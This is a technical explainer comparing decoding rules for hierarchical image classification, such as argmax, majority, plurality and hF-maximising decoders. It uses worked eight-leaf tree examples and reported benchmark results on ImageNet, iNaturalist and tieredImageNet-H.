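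If the argmax label is right on a clear photograph and wrong on a damaged copy, probability must have shifted unevenly, with some leaves gaining more than others. A small shift can be enough. In the original eight-leaf example, golden retriever had 0.40 and Labrador 0.30. Moving 0.06 from golden retriever to Labrador changes the argmax label to "Labrador" but leaves "dog" at 0.70, so the majority label doesn't change and is still correct.

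Mixing with unequal probabilities can also change the argmax label. Suppose that a network's outputs move towards the class frequencies in its training data, where Labradors' share is ten percentage points larger than golden retrievers'. If the outputs start at 0.80 for golden retriever and 0.12 for Labrador, the argmax label changes to "Labrador" at s = 0.68 / 0.78 = 0.87.

### When the two labels contradict each other

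The majority node does not always contain the most probable leaf. Suppose a tree has two branches, animals and instruments, and a classifier gives a probability of 0.30 to guitar, the only instrument, and 0.10 to each of seven animals. Argmax decoding gives "guitar", which has a 30% chance of being right, while majority decoding gives "animal", which has a 70% chance. If every leaf is two steps below the root, the expected tree distance is 2.8 for "guitar" and 1.6 for "animal".

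Majority decoding differs from an earlier method by Davis and co-workers, described by Valmadre, which starts at the argmax leaf and climbs until the label is probable enough. With a threshold of one half, the earlier method would climb from "guitar" to "instrument", which also has a probability of only 0.30, and then to the root, which is uninformative.

If a leaf has more than half of the probability, argmax and majority decoding both choose it, so their labels can contradict each other only when no leaf has more than half.

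### Other rules that always choose a leaf

Some decoders use the tree but always give a leaf label. *No Cost Likelihood Manipulation at Test Time for Making Better Mistakes* (Karthik, Prabhu and colleagues, 2021) chooses the leaf that minimises the expected height of its lowest common ancestor with the true leaf. That ancestor is the most specific node that contains both leaves, and its height is the number of steps down to its furthest leaf. In the eight-leaf tree, the height is 1 for two different dog breeds and 3 for a dog and a guitar.

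When all leaves are equally deep, this height is half the tree distance between the two leaves. The rule then has the same objective as majority decoding but can't use general labels. This can lead to odd choices. In the guitar example, the expected height is 1.4 for "guitar" and 1.2 for any one of the seven animals. The rule picks an animal with a 10% chance of being right over "guitar", which has a 30% chance, because a wrong animal label would be a milder mistake on average.

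Karthik and colleagues prove that their rule gives the same label as argmax decoding whenever one leaf has more than half of the probability. Let i be that leaf, j any other leaf, and h the height of their lowest common ancestor. If the true leaf is not under that ancestor, choosing i and choosing j carry the same penalty. True leaves under the ancestor add at least h × p(i) to the expected penalty for choosing j, and at most h × (1 − p(i)) to the expected penalty for choosing i. Since p(i) is above one half, i has the lower expected penalty.

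Modern networks often give one leaf more than half of the probability, so the rule seldom changes the first answer. It affects the ranking of the other classes more. Jain, Karthik and Gandhi (2023), in *Test-Time Amendment with a Coarse Classifier for Fine-Grained Classification*, applied it to a network trained on the 2019 edition of iNaturalist. The share of wrong first answers rose only from 36.44% to 36.51%, but the average height of the common ancestor with the true species, taken over the 20 highest-ranked species, fell from 3.25 to 1.86.

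Jain and colleagues propose a different rule. They multiply each leaf's probability by its parent's, rescale the results to sum to one, and choose the leaf with the highest score. Before rescaling, a leaf with probability 0.30 under a parent with 0.30 scores 0.09, so it ranks below a leaf with 0.20 under a parent with 0.60, which scores 0.12. Two leaves with the same parent always keep their original order.

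In the full version of the method, the parent's probability comes from a second network trained only on the coarser classes. If that network ranks the true parent first, the rule can't lower the true leaf's probability, because rescaling divides by a weighted average of the parents' probabilities, which can't exceed the true parent's probability. On iNaturalist, a second network trained on 72 genera reduced the error from 36.44% to 35.33%. Using the sum from the original network as the parent's probability only reduced it to 36.36%, a change hardly larger than the variation between training runs. The improvement seems to come from the second network's extra information, not from the multiplication.

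Top-down decoding starts at the root and moves to the most probable child at each step until it reaches a leaf. In the guitar example, it goes to "animal" and then has to pick one of seven equally probable animals. It takes the same first steps as majority decoding but continues even when the evidence doesn't support a more specific label.

### Plurality decoding

Plurality decoding can give general labels but does not require a majority. Valmadre defines it as choosing the most informative node that is more probable than every node except its ancestors. The majority node always meets this condition, so the plurality label is at least as specific as the majority label.

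Majority and plurality decoding give different labels when a node is clearly more probable than its competitors but has a probability below one half. When damage halved the size of the features in the eight-leaf example, the probability of "dog" fell to 0.48, while "cat" had 0.23 and "instrument" had 0.30. Majority decoding then gives "animal", which has 0.70. Plurality decoding gives "dog", because no competing node has more than 0.30, but it doesn't go as far as "golden retriever", which at 0.26 is less probable than "instrument".

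Valmadre tested plurality decoding on iNaturalist and found it more specific than majority decoding, as expected. But lowering the majority threshold below one half gave a better trade-off between correctness and specificity.

### Tree distance on real networks

Plaud and colleagues measured the average tree distance of these rules on 15,200 undamaged ImageNet photographs. These are the results for five of the networks they tested; lower distances are better. "Expected height" is Karthik and colleagues' rule, and "parent-weighted" is the one-network version of Jain and colleagues' rule.

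| Network | Majority | Argmax | Plurality | Top-down | Expected height | Parent-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2.12 | 2.54 | 2.26 | 2.59 | 2.40 | 2.51 |
| VGG-11 | 1.41 | 1.60 | 1.47 | 1.62 | 1.53 | 1.57 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| EfficientNetV2-S | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.73 |

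Majority decoding helps the weaker networks most. It lowers AlexNet's average distance by 0.42 compared with argmax decoding, but ViT-B/16's by only 0.05. The two rules give different labels only when no leaf has a majority, which presumably happens more often with a weaker network.

On ConvNeXt-Tiny and EfficientNetV2-S, majority decoding does slightly worse than argmax decoding, although it provably gives the lowest possible expected distance when the probabilities are right. These two networks' probabilities are therefore probably wrong. If they are too low for the correct leaves, majority decoding will choose general labels too often. The plurality results fit this explanation, since plurality decoding chooses general labels less often and does best of the six rules on both networks.

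## How does a decoder choose when it maximises an expected score?

An expected-score decoder needs a score S(h, l), a number for how good the answer h is when the true leaf is l. The decoder does not know the true leaf, so it averages the score over all the leaves, weighting each by its probability:

expected score of h = Σ p(l) × S(h, l)

The decoder computes the average of S for every candidate answer and returns the candidate with the highest average, or the lowest if S is a cost such as tree distance. The principle is old, and Plaud and colleagues cite textbooks from 1973 and 1985 for it. Bi and Kwok had also applied it to hierarchies in which one item can have several true labels, in *Hierarchical Multilabel Classification with Minimum Bayes Risk*.

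Argmax decoding is the special case in which only leaves are candidates and the score is 1 for the exact leaf and 0 for anything else, so a leaf's expected score is its probability. Majority decoding is the special case in which every node is a candidate and the score is the negative of the tree distance.

A score that rewarded only correctness would always favour the root, so a useful score has to give more credit for a correct breed than for a correct "animal". How much more depends on what the label is for.

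### Rewarding information

The simplest fix is to score a correct label by its information, I(n), and a wrong label as zero. The expected score is then I(n)p(n), the expected information. For the photograph in the eight-leaf example, this is 3 × 0.40 = 1.20 bits for "golden retriever", 2 × 0.70 = 1.40 bits for "dog" and 0.86 bits for "animal", so the decoder returns "dog".

Majority decoding gives the same label here, but for a different reason. Under expected information, a child beats its parent when

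p(child) / p(parent) > I(parent) / I(child)

For the decoder to choose a child label over its parent, the child needs a large enough share of the parent's probability, not of the total. Golden retriever would need two thirds of dog's probability, but it has 57%.

In a big tree the required share can be much smaller. Among ImageNet's 1,000 classes, "dog" provides about 3.1 bits and a breed about 10. Ignoring the nodes in between, the decoder chooses a breed over "dog" when the breed has more than about 31% of dog's probability. If "dog" had a probability of 0.95 and one breed had 0.32, the decoder would name the breed, which has a 68% chance of being wrong.

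A decoder that maximises expected information also never chooses the root, because the root's information is zero. If all eight leaves have probability 0.125, "dog" and "animal" both have an expected information of 0.5 bits, tied with the other nodes at their levels. The decoder would name one of these nodes, even though the probabilities contain no evidence about the image.

Deng and colleagues add a constant λ to the reward, so that the decoder maximises (I(n) + λ)p(n). The constant is a flat bonus for being correct. It also works as a fine for being wrong, because

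(I(n) + λ)p(n) = I(n)p(n) − λ(1 − p(n)) + λ

and the last term is the same for every node. These are the expected scores in the eight-leaf example:

| Label | λ = 0 | λ = 5 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| golden retriever | 1.20 | 3.20 | 5.20 |
| dog | **1.40** | 4.90 | 8.40 |
| animal | 0.86 | **5.16** | 9.46 |
| root | 0 | 5.00 | **10.00** |

The label changes from "dog" to "animal" at λ = 3.4 and from "animal" to the root at λ = 6.1. As λ grows without limit, the decoder returns the root for every photograph, unless some other node has a probability of 1. Deng and colleagues tune λ to reach a chosen accuracy. Their method works with any non-negative reward, not only information.

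### Partial credit for near misses

Expected information treats all wrong answers alike, so "Labrador" is as bad as "guitar" for a golden retriever. Similarity scores give partial credit. The best known comes from Wu and Palmer (1994), in *Verb Semantics and Lexical Selection*:

Wu-Palmer similarity = 2 × depth of the lowest common ancestor / (depth of the prediction + depth of the true leaf)

The lowest common ancestor is the most specific node containing both the answer and the true label. An exact answer scores 1. If the photograph shows a Labrador, "dog" scores 4/5 and "golden retriever" scores 4/6. "Guitar" scores 0 because it shares only the root with "Labrador", and the root has depth 0.

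In the eight-leaf example, the expected similarity is 0.65 for "golden retriever", 0.62 for "dog" and 0.43 for "animal". The decoder therefore returns the breed, even though the breed is more likely to be wrong than right. Its expected similarity is highest because a wrong breed still gets two thirds of the full score if the animal is a dog.

Zhao similarity, named after the first author of a 2017 paper, replaces each depth in the Wu-Palmer formula with the node's information. The two scores are identical in the eight-leaf tree, where depth equals information, but they differ in lopsided trees because Wu-Palmer similarity ignores how many leaves a node covers. For example, confusing two ImageNet dog breeds whose lowest common ancestor is "dog" gives a Zhao similarity of about 3.1/10 = 0.31. Confusing two birds whose lowest common ancestor is "bird" gives about 0.41, because "bird" covers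 fewer leaves and so provides more information.

### Ruling out nodes before the search

None of these similarity scores has a shortcut as simple as choosing the deepest node with a probability above one half. Computing the expected score of every node in tieredImageNet-H, which has 843 nodes and 608 leaves, means adding up 512,544 terms for each photograph. Plaud and colleagues reduce this work by using only the nodes' probabilities to eliminate most of them.

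Their method applies to costs that they call hierarchically reasonable, which means that two conditions hold for every node and its parent:

- If the node is wrong, it costs more than its parent. For a photograph of a guitar, "piano" should cost more than "musical instrument".
- If the node is correct, it costs less than its parent. For the same photograph, "musical instrument" should cost less than "object".

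A step down from a parent to a node n is therefore a bet, which saves something if n is correct and costs something extra if it is wrong. The amounts can depend on the true leaf. Let a be the smallest possible saving and A the largest, and let b be the smallest possible extra cost and B the largest. Then:

- If p(n) > B / (B + a), the parent can't be the best answer.
- If p(n) < b / (b + A), n can't be the best answer.

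The upper threshold follows from the worst case. On average, stepping down from the parent to n gains at least p(n) × a and loses at most (1 − p(n)) × B. If the minimum gain is larger than the maximum loss, n has a higher expected score than its parent. The lower threshold follows in the same way from the best case.

For tree distance, all four amounts are 1, so both thresholds are one half and no nodes are left to search over. This again gives majority decoding. With other amounts, the thresholds usually differ, and they leave undecided any node whose probability lies between them.

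The algorithm has three steps:

1. Sum the leaf probabilities to get p(n) for every node.
2. Discard every node that a threshold rules out.
3. Compute the expected cost of each remaining node and return the cheapest.

The thresholds depend only on the tree and the cost, so the decoder can compute them once and reuse them for every photograph.

Wu-Palmer and Zhao similarities, converted to penalties, don't quite meet the first condition. If the photograph shows a piano, "cat" and "Persian cat" both score 0, so the more specific mistake is penalised no more than the general one. Plaud and colleagues therefore allow a tie when the node and the true leaf share only the root. The thresholds then apply to a node's share of the probability in its top-level branch, such as "animal", instead of to its total probability.

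In the eight-leaf tree, the Wu-Palmer thresholds for a leaf are 0.25 and 0.40 of its branch's probability. "Animal" has a probability of 0.86, so the thresholds for the animal leaves are 0.215 and 0.344. "Golden retriever", at 0.40, is above the upper threshold, which rules out its parent, "dog". "Labrador", at 0.30, is between the two and remains a candidate, while both cats are below the lower threshold and are eliminated. Six of the tree's 15 nodes remain, including four instruments with tiny probabilities, because their thresholds depend only on the probability of "instrument". The final search selects "golden retriever".

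Checking every node takes time proportional to the number of nodes times the number of leaves. Plaud and colleagues prove that their algorithm takes time proportional to the tree's depth times the number of leaves, plus the number of nodes. For tieredImageNet-H, which has 12 levels, 608 leaves and 843 nodes, this reduces 843 × 608 = 512,544 to 12 × 608 + 843 = 8,139. They treat the lowest threshold as a constant in the proof, but a cost function with very low thresholds would leave more nodes to search.

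### Precision, recall and hF

The hierarchical F-score, hF, compares sets of nodes. The predicted set contains the predicted node and all its ancestors, including the root, and the true set contains the true leaf and all its ancestors. Hierarchical precision is the share of the predicted set that is also in the true set. Hierarchical recall is the share of the true set that is also in the predicted set. The score combines them with a weight β:

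hF = (1 + β²) / (β² / recall + 1 / precision)

With β = 1, written hF1, precision and recall count equally. With β = 2, recall has twice the importance of precision, and β = 0.5 favours precision. For a photograph of a Labrador, the scores are:

| Answer | Wu-Palmer | Precision | Recall | hF1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labrador | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| dog | 0.80 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| golden retriever | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
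| animal | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| root | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| guitar | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A correct general label has perfect precision but lower recall, while a wrong leaf lowers both. "Guitar" still gets 0.25, which is rather high, because every set contains the root. *Hierarchy-Aware Supervised Uncertainty Estimation for Black-box LLM Taxonomic Reasoning* (2026) uses hF to give partial credit to language models that classify organisms. It leaves out kingdom and phylum because they are the same for all of its samples.

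Unlike the other scores, hF can also score answers made of several nodes, such as "golden retriever or cat". The predicted set then contains those nodes and all their ancestors.

### Finding the best hF1 answer

The number of possible answers grows very quickly once an answer can contain several nodes. The eight-leaf tree already has 676, not counting redundant ones such as "dog or animal", and tieredImageNet-H has about 10^183 answers made of leaves alone. The best answer under hF1 is still easy to find, especially if all leaves have the same depth D.

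Suppose the predicted set contains k nodes. The true set always contains D + 1 nodes, so the score simplifies to

hF1 = 2 × (number of shared nodes) / (k + D + 1)

The decoder doesn't know which nodes are shared, but a node n is in the true set exactly when the true leaf is under it, which has probability p(n). The expected number of shared nodes is therefore the sum of the predicted nodes' probabilities:

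expected hF1 = 2 × (sum of the k probabilities) / (k + D + 1)

The best set of k nodes is the k most probable ones. A parent is at least as probable as its child, so this set includes every ancestor of its nodes, as long as ties go to the parent. The decoder ranks the nodes by probability, tries k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and keeps the set with the highest expected score.

In the eight-leaf tree, D is 3 and the ranking starts with the root, animal, dog and golden retriever. The score is 2 × 2.56 / 7 = 0.731 for the first three nodes and 2 × 2.96 / 8 = 0.740 for the first four. Adding Labrador lowers it to 0.724, so the best set has four nodes and the answer is "golden retriever".

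Adding another node raises the expected hF1 only if the node's probability is more than half the current expected score. After the decoder adds "dog", that threshold is 0.731 / 2 = 0.37, so it also adds golden retriever, which has a probability of 0.40. The threshold then stays at 0.37, which excludes Labrador. No later node is more probable than Labrador, so the decoder can stop there.

The expected score is at most 1, so the threshold is at most one half. When all leaves are equally deep, the best hF1 answer therefore includes every node with a probability above one half. It is always at least as specific as the majority label, and often more specific.

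The hF score can differ between answers that mean the same thing. In the eight-leaf tree, "golden retriever or Labrador" covers the same leaves as "dog". Naming both breeds is effectively riskier, because it scores higher than "dog" for a photograph of a Labrador (0.89 against 0.86) but lower for a photograph of a tabby (0.44 against 0.57).

### How β sets caution

The same derivation works for any β. The expected score of the k most probable nodes becomes

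(1 + β²) × (sum of the k probabilities) / (k + β²(D + 1))

and another node helps only if its probability is above the current expected score divided by 1 + β². For β = 0.5, the decoder divides by 1.25, so a node may need a probability of up to 0.8. For β = 2, it divides by 5, so 0.2 is always enough. In the eight-leaf example, the expected scores are:

| k | Node added | p(n) | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 2 |
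|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | root | 1.00 | 0.625 | 0.400 | 0.294 |
| 2 | animal | 0.86 | 0.775 | 0.620 | 0.517 |
| 3 | dog | 0.70 | **0.800** | 0.731 | 0.674 |
| 4 | golden retriever | 0.40 | 0.740 | **0.740** | 0.740 |
| 5 | Labrador | 0.30 | 0.679 | 0.724 | 0.776 |
| 6 | cat | 0.16 | 0.611 | 0.684 | **0.777** |
| 7 | instrument | 0.14 | 0.556 | 0.647 | 0.774 |

With β = 0.5 the decoder returns "dog", with β = 1 it returns "golden retriever", and with β = 2 it returns "golden retriever, Labrador or cat". A higher β makes the decoder risk more wrong nodes by listing more possibilities, without increasing its confidence in any one breed. It does this because missing the true leaf lowers the score more than including a few wrong nodes.

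Plaud and colleagues also prove a bound that holds when leaves have different depths. A node can't be part of the best answer if its probability is below

1 / (1 + β²(depth + 1))

where depth is that of the deepest leaf under the node. With equal depths, the bound follows from the stopping rule. The root alone has an expected score of (1 + β²) / (1 + β²(D + 1)), and the best answer scores at least that much. Dividing by 1 + β² gives the bound.

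At depth 12, the maximum in tieredImageNet-H, the bound is about 0.24 for β = 0.5, 0.07 for β = 1 and 0.02 for β = 2. These are minimum requirements, so a node above the bound may still be left out of the answer. In the eight-leaf tree, the bound for β = 1 is 0.20, but a node needed 0.37.

### When leaves have different depths

In a tree with uneven branches, the true set's size depends on the true leaf, so node probabilities alone no longer give the right ranking. For each k, Plaud and colleagues instead give node n the value

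Σ p(l) × (1 + β²) / (k + β²(depth of l + 1))

where the sum runs over the leaves under n. Shallow leaves count slightly more. The expected score of a set of k nodes is the sum of their values, so the decoder again takes the k best. The values change with k, so it has to rank the nodes again each time.

The exclusion bound limits how many values of k the decoder must try. Nodes at the same depth don't overlap, so their probabilities sum to at most 1, and the probabilities in a tree with levels 0 to 12 sum to at most 13. With β = 1, every node in the answer must have a probability of at least 1/14, so the answer has at most 13 × 14 = 182 nodes. The running time is proportional to the number of nodes times the square of the depth, instead of growing exponentially.

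### Other answers made of several nodes

Related research drops the tree and lets the decoder return any set of classes. Mortier, Wydmuch and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Set-Valued Prediction in Multi-Class Classification*, look for the set with the highest expected score. With K classes there are 2^K − 1 non-empty sets, and *Compact set-valued deep ensembling in multi-class classification* (2026) points out that comparing them all often takes too much computation. The decoder can avoid this if a set's score depends only on its size when it contains the true class, and is zero otherwise. The best set of size s then consists of the s most probable classes, so the decoder only has to compare K sets.

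A set chosen this way may be a scattered list that is hard to describe. Restricting the decoder to a single node avoids this but may be too restrictive. In *Set-valued prediction in hierarchical classification with constrained representation complexity*, Mortier, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2022) let the user set a maximum number of classes and a maximum number of nodes, and the decoder finds the most probable set within those limits.

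In one example, the decoder could name at most five species for a photograph of a greater periwinkle. When allowed one node, it answered with a columbine, which has similar flowers but belongs to a different genus. When allowed two, it answered with the columbine or either of two periwinkles, one of which was the right species. Across a test set with 1,000 plant species, the share of answers containing the true species rose from 52% with one node to 62% with two, 67% with three and 72% with no limit on nodes. Some of that gain is due to longer answers, since the average number of species per answer rose from 2.1 to 3.3, 3.9 and 5.0.

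The paper's fastest search took about 1 millisecond per plant photograph, compared with about 70 milliseconds for a general-purpose optimiser. But it needs a classifier that assigns probabilities from the root down. That classifier identified the right species in only 43% of photographs, while an ordinary softmax classifier did so in 49%.

### Running times

Plaud and colleagues' measurements put most of their algorithms at one to three milliseconds per photograph. (The main text of their paper gives a few microseconds, which doesn't match its own table of times.) These are the average times in milliseconds, using networks fine-tuned on iNaturalist and ready-trained networks for tieredImageNet-H:

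| Decoder | iNaturalist 2019 | tieredImageNet-H |
|---|---|---|
| Wu-Palmer, checking every node | 289.8 | 125.7 |
| Wu-Palmer, with thresholds | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| Zhao, with thresholds | 13.3 | 3.5 |
| hF, β = 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| hF, β = 1 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| hF, β = 2 | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| Expected information | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Argmax | 0.02 | 0.01 |

The thresholds make the search between 22 and 127 times faster. For the 15,200 test photographs in tieredImageNet-H, Wu-Palmer decoding takes about 23 seconds instead of 32 minutes. Zhao decoding is slowest on iNaturalist, probably because its thresholds rule out fewer nodes there. hF decoding takes longer as β rises, as expected, since the bound lets more nodes through.

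Argmax decoding is still about a hundred times faster than hF1 decoding. A millisecond hardly matters to someone identifying one photograph, but it could in a system that processes thousands per second.

### Does matching the decoder to the score help?

On real networks it usually does, but not by much when the photographs are clear. These are the average hF scores, out of 100, for VGG-11 on undamaged photographs from tieredImageNet-H. "Matched" is the decoder that maximises the score in that row:

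| Score | Matched | Majority | Argmax | Expected information | Deng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hF, β = 0.5 | 93.15 | 92.61 | 90.60 | 91.83 | 92.10 |
| hF, β = 1 | 91.07 | 90.66 | 90.57 | 90.64 | 90.64 |
| hF, β = 2 | 92.06 | 89.22 | 90.60 | 89.70 | 89.70 |

Majority decoding comes close to the matched decoder when precision matters most, and argmax decoding does better than majority decoding when recall matters most. The matched decoder's lead is largest for β = 2, but that comparison is a little unfair because only the matched decoder, of the three, can return several nodes. Plaud and colleagues also tried a simple heuristic that returns several nodes, but it did poorly.

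The gains are small because the decoders usually agree when a network is confident. The gains can be larger when the probabilities are more spread out. One network, trained to place related classes close together, scored 74.7 with the matched decoder for β = 2, 69.3 with argmax decoding and 62.1 with majority decoding.

A decoder designed to maximise a score can also do slightly worse on that score than another decoder. With ConvNeXt-Tiny, argmax decoding got an hF1 of 95.22, while the decoder designed to maximise hF1 got 95.13. For β = 0.5, majority decoding got 95.82, while the decoder designed for that score got 95.63. These results, like the model's tree distances, suggest that ConvNeXt-Tiny's probabilities are wrong.

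One way to look for such errors is to compare the expected score with the average score the decoder actually gets. The two can agree even when the probabilities are wrong. Futami, Huang and Takeuchi (2026), in *Hierarchical Utility Calibration for Structured Multiclass Decisions*, prove that the difference between them is the sum of contributions from each branching point in the tree. In their four-leaf example, an error at the top split puts the actual score 0.1 above the expected score, but an error further down offsets this by 0.1, so the two scores match. Futami and colleagues therefore measure the error at each branching point separately and correct only those where it is too large.

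## How do the three decoders answer as one image gets blurrier?

This example uses invented probabilities for one photograph of a golden retriever at four levels of blur, classified with the eight-leaf tree. Plaud and colleagues ran the same kind of test on a real photograph, but their tree has 608 leaves, too many for adding up the probabilities by hand.

| | Level 0 (clear) | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 (blurriest) |
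|---|---|---|---|---|
| golden retriever | 0.80 | 0.42 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Labrador | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| tabby | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Persian | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| each of the four instruments | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.065 | 0.07 |
| **dog** | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| **cat** | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| **animal** | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| **instrument** | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
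| entropy | 1.12 bits | 2.15 bits | 2.75 bits | 2.85 bits |

The rows in bold are sums. At level 1, for instance, p(dog) = 0.42 + 0.34 = 0.76, and p(animal) = 0.76 + 0.06 + 0.06 = 0.88.

The blur first makes the two breeds hard to tell apart, then makes dogs hard to tell from cats. The probabilities were chosen to shift unevenly because flattening them uniformly would never have changed the argmax label.

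### The answers

Each cell gives the label, its information in bits, and its hF1 score against the true label, "golden retriever". Labels are correct unless marked wrong.

| Rule | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argmax | golden retriever, 3 bits, 1.00 | golden retriever, 3 bits, 1.00 | Labrador (wrong), 3 bits, 0.75 | tabby (wrong), 3 bits, 0.50 |
| Majority | golden retriever, 3 bits, 1.00 | dog, 2 bits, 0.86 | dog, 2 bits, 0.86 | animal, 1 bit, 0.67 |
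| Expected hF1, any number of nodes | golden retriever, 3 bits, 1.00 | golden retriever, 3 bits, 1.00 | dog, 2 bits, 0.86 | dog or cat, 1 bit, 0.75 |
| Expected hF1, one node only | golden retriever, 3 bits, 1.00 | golden retriever, 3 bits, 1.00 | dog, 2 bits, 0.86 | dog, 2 bits, 0.86 |
| Expected information | golden retriever, 3 bits, 1.00 | dog, 2 bits, 0.86 | dog, 2 bits, 0.86 | dog, 2 bits, 0.86 |

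"Dog or cat" counts as correct because one of its two nodes contains the true leaf. It gives 1 bit because it leaves four of the eight leaves possible.

"Tabby" still earns 2 × 2 / 8 = 0.50, because it shares the root and "animal" with the true leaf.

Plain accuracy would score "dog", "Labrador" and "tabby" all as zero. In *Evaluation Measures for Hierarchical Classification*, Kosmopoulos, Partalas and colleagues (2013) object to this kind of scoring because it penalises a near miss as much as an answer from an unrelated branch. They call an answer like "dog" an under-specialisation error and argue that its penalty should depend on its distance from the true class.

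### Level 1: two rules give up the breed

On the clear photograph, golden retriever has 0.80 and every rule names it. At level 1 it has 0.42, and the rules split.

Argmax decoding still returns "golden retriever", because its probability is 0.42 and Labrador's is 0.34. Majority decoding moves up to "dog", because no leaf has more than half of the probability. The expected tree distance to the true leaf is 1.72 steps from "dog" and 1.88 from "golden retriever".

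Expected information also gives "dog", with 2 × 0.76 = 1.52 bits against 3 × 0.42 = 1.26 bits for the breed.

Expected hF1 keeps the breed, but only just. The decoder adds up the probabilities of the nodes in each answer, doubles the sum and divides it by the number of nodes plus four:

- dog: 2 × (1 + 0.88 + 0.76) / 7 = 0.754
- golden retriever: 2 × (1 + 0.88 + 0.76 + 0.42) / 8 = 0.765
- golden retriever or Labrador: 2 × (1 + 0.88 + 0.76 + 0.42 + 0.34) / 9 = 0.756

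The breed wins because it needs only 0.377, half the expected score for "dog", rather than a majority. The two breeds share 0.76 at level 1, so one of them must have at least 0.38, and this decoder could not have answered "dog" however they split it.

Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) proved in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* that, if the probabilities are calibrated, the same threshold, half of the best achievable score, applies to the ordinary, non-hierarchical F1 score.

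Lipton and colleagues also point out an odd consequence: whether a label passes depends on the probabilities of all the other labels. In one of their examples, an item with probability 0.1 passes if it is the most probable in its batch. In a large batch where everything else has probability 0.5, it would need more than about 1/3.

Something similar happens to the retriever. At level 1, the best hF1 answer leaves out Labrador, which has a probability of 0.34. At level 3, it includes cat, which has 0.35, and it would have included cat at 0.34 too. Blur lowers the best achievable hF1 score, which in turn lowers the threshold for including a label, so this decoder accepts less probable labels on blurrier images, while majority decoding always requires a probability above 0.5.

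### Level 2: argmax makes its first mistake

Labrador now has 0.27 and golden retriever 0.24, so argmax decoding gives the wrong breed. The other rules still answer "dog", though by different margins.

Majority decoding only narrowly answers "dog". That label has a probability of 0.51, and if another 0.02 had moved from the dogs to the cats, the answer would have been "animal".

Expected hF1 is 0.643 for "dog", 0.630 for "Labrador" and 0.580 for "animal". A breed would have needed more than 0.643 / 2 = 0.32. The same 0.02 shift to the cats would have left this decoder at "dog". Expected information favors "dog" by a wider margin, with 1.02 bits for "dog", 0.81 for "Labrador" and 0.74 for "animal".

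### Level 3: the dogs and cats run together

Entropy rises by only 0.10 bits between levels 2 and 3, but the answers from argmax, majority and unrestricted hF1 decoding all change. They change because the probability of "dog" falls by 0.14, with 0.12 of that moving to the cats. The probability of "animal" therefore barely changes.

Argmax decoding returns "tabby", which has a probability of 0.20, against 0.19 for golden retriever. The label is a cat even though "dog" is slightly more probable than "cat", because tabby has a larger share of the total cat probability than either dog breed has of the total dog probability. The expected tree distance of "tabby" is 3.46 steps, which is worse than the 3 steps expected for the root, a label that gives no information about the photograph.

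Majority decoding drops "dog", which has 0.37, and returns "animal", which has 0.72.

Expected information is nearly the same for the leading candidates, at 0.74 bits for "dog", 0.72 for "animal" and 0.70 for "cat". Valmadre notes that although probability falls and information rises on the way down a tree, their product can rise or fall. Here it rises from "animal" to "dog" and then falls to 0.57 at "golden retriever". The version by Deng and colleagues adds a constant bonus for being correct, and a bonus of 0.06 bits is enough to change the answer from "dog" to "animal".

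Expected hF1 gives its first answer with two nodes:

- animal: 2 × (1 + 0.72) / 6 = 0.573
- dog: 2 × (1 + 0.72 + 0.37) / 7 = 0.597
- dog or cat: 2 × (1 + 0.72 + 0.37 + 0.35) / 8 = 0.610

Adding "instrument" as well would lower the score to 0.604.

### "Dog or cat" and "animal"

In this tree the only animals are dogs and cats, so "dog or cat" and "animal" mean the same thing. Mortier, Javanmardi and colleagues (*Conformal Prediction in Hierarchical Classification with Constrained Representation Complexity*, 2025) would treat them as the same answer. They measure an answer's complexity by the smallest number of nodes that can express it, which is one in both cases.

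The hF1 score does distinguish them. For a photograph of a golden retriever, it gives "dog or cat" 0.75 and "animal" 0.67, because "dog or cat" is a deeper node on the true path. *Revisiting Hierarchical Text Classification* (2024) describes the underlying weakness, that hF1 equates depth with specificity.

When the decoder may return only one node, it replaces "dog or cat" with "dog". The node "animal" has the same meaning as "dog or cat", but "dog" has a higher expected score. The restriction therefore makes the answer more specific and cuts its chance of being right from 0.72 to 0.37.

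The same limit on the number of nodes has the opposite effect on Mortier and colleagues' method, which must make its answers broad enough to include the true class at a chosen rate. For a photograph of bird's-foot trefoil, a yellow wildflower, the one-node answer was the root, which covers all 1,000 plant species in the dataset. With up to three nodes, the answer was three species that look alike, including the right one. An hF1 decoder has no required rate to meet, so it can respond to a tighter limit by giving a narrower answer that is more likely to be wrong.

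### A correct label with a probability of 0.37

"Dog" is correct at level 3, but it was more likely to be wrong. If the probabilities are trustworthy, then among 100 photographs with exactly these numbers, about 37 show dogs, 35 show cats and 28 show instruments. These are the hF1 scores for each case:

| Answer | If it is a dog (0.37) | If it is a cat (0.35) | If it is an instrument (0.28) | Expected hF1 |
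|---|---|---|---|---|
| animal | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.573 |
| dog | 0.857 | 0.571 | 0.286 | 0.597 |
| dog or cat | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.250 | 0.610 |

"Dog" scores 0.190 more than "animal" if the photograph shows a dog, 0.095 less if it shows a cat, and 0.048 less if it shows an instrument. The gain is large enough that "dog" has the higher expected score even though it is wrong 63% of the time. Maximising the expected score can therefore produce an answer that is probably wrong. If the probabilities are trustworthy, majority decoding always gives an answer that is probably correct. Here it answers "animal", which would be right for about 72 of the 100 photographs.

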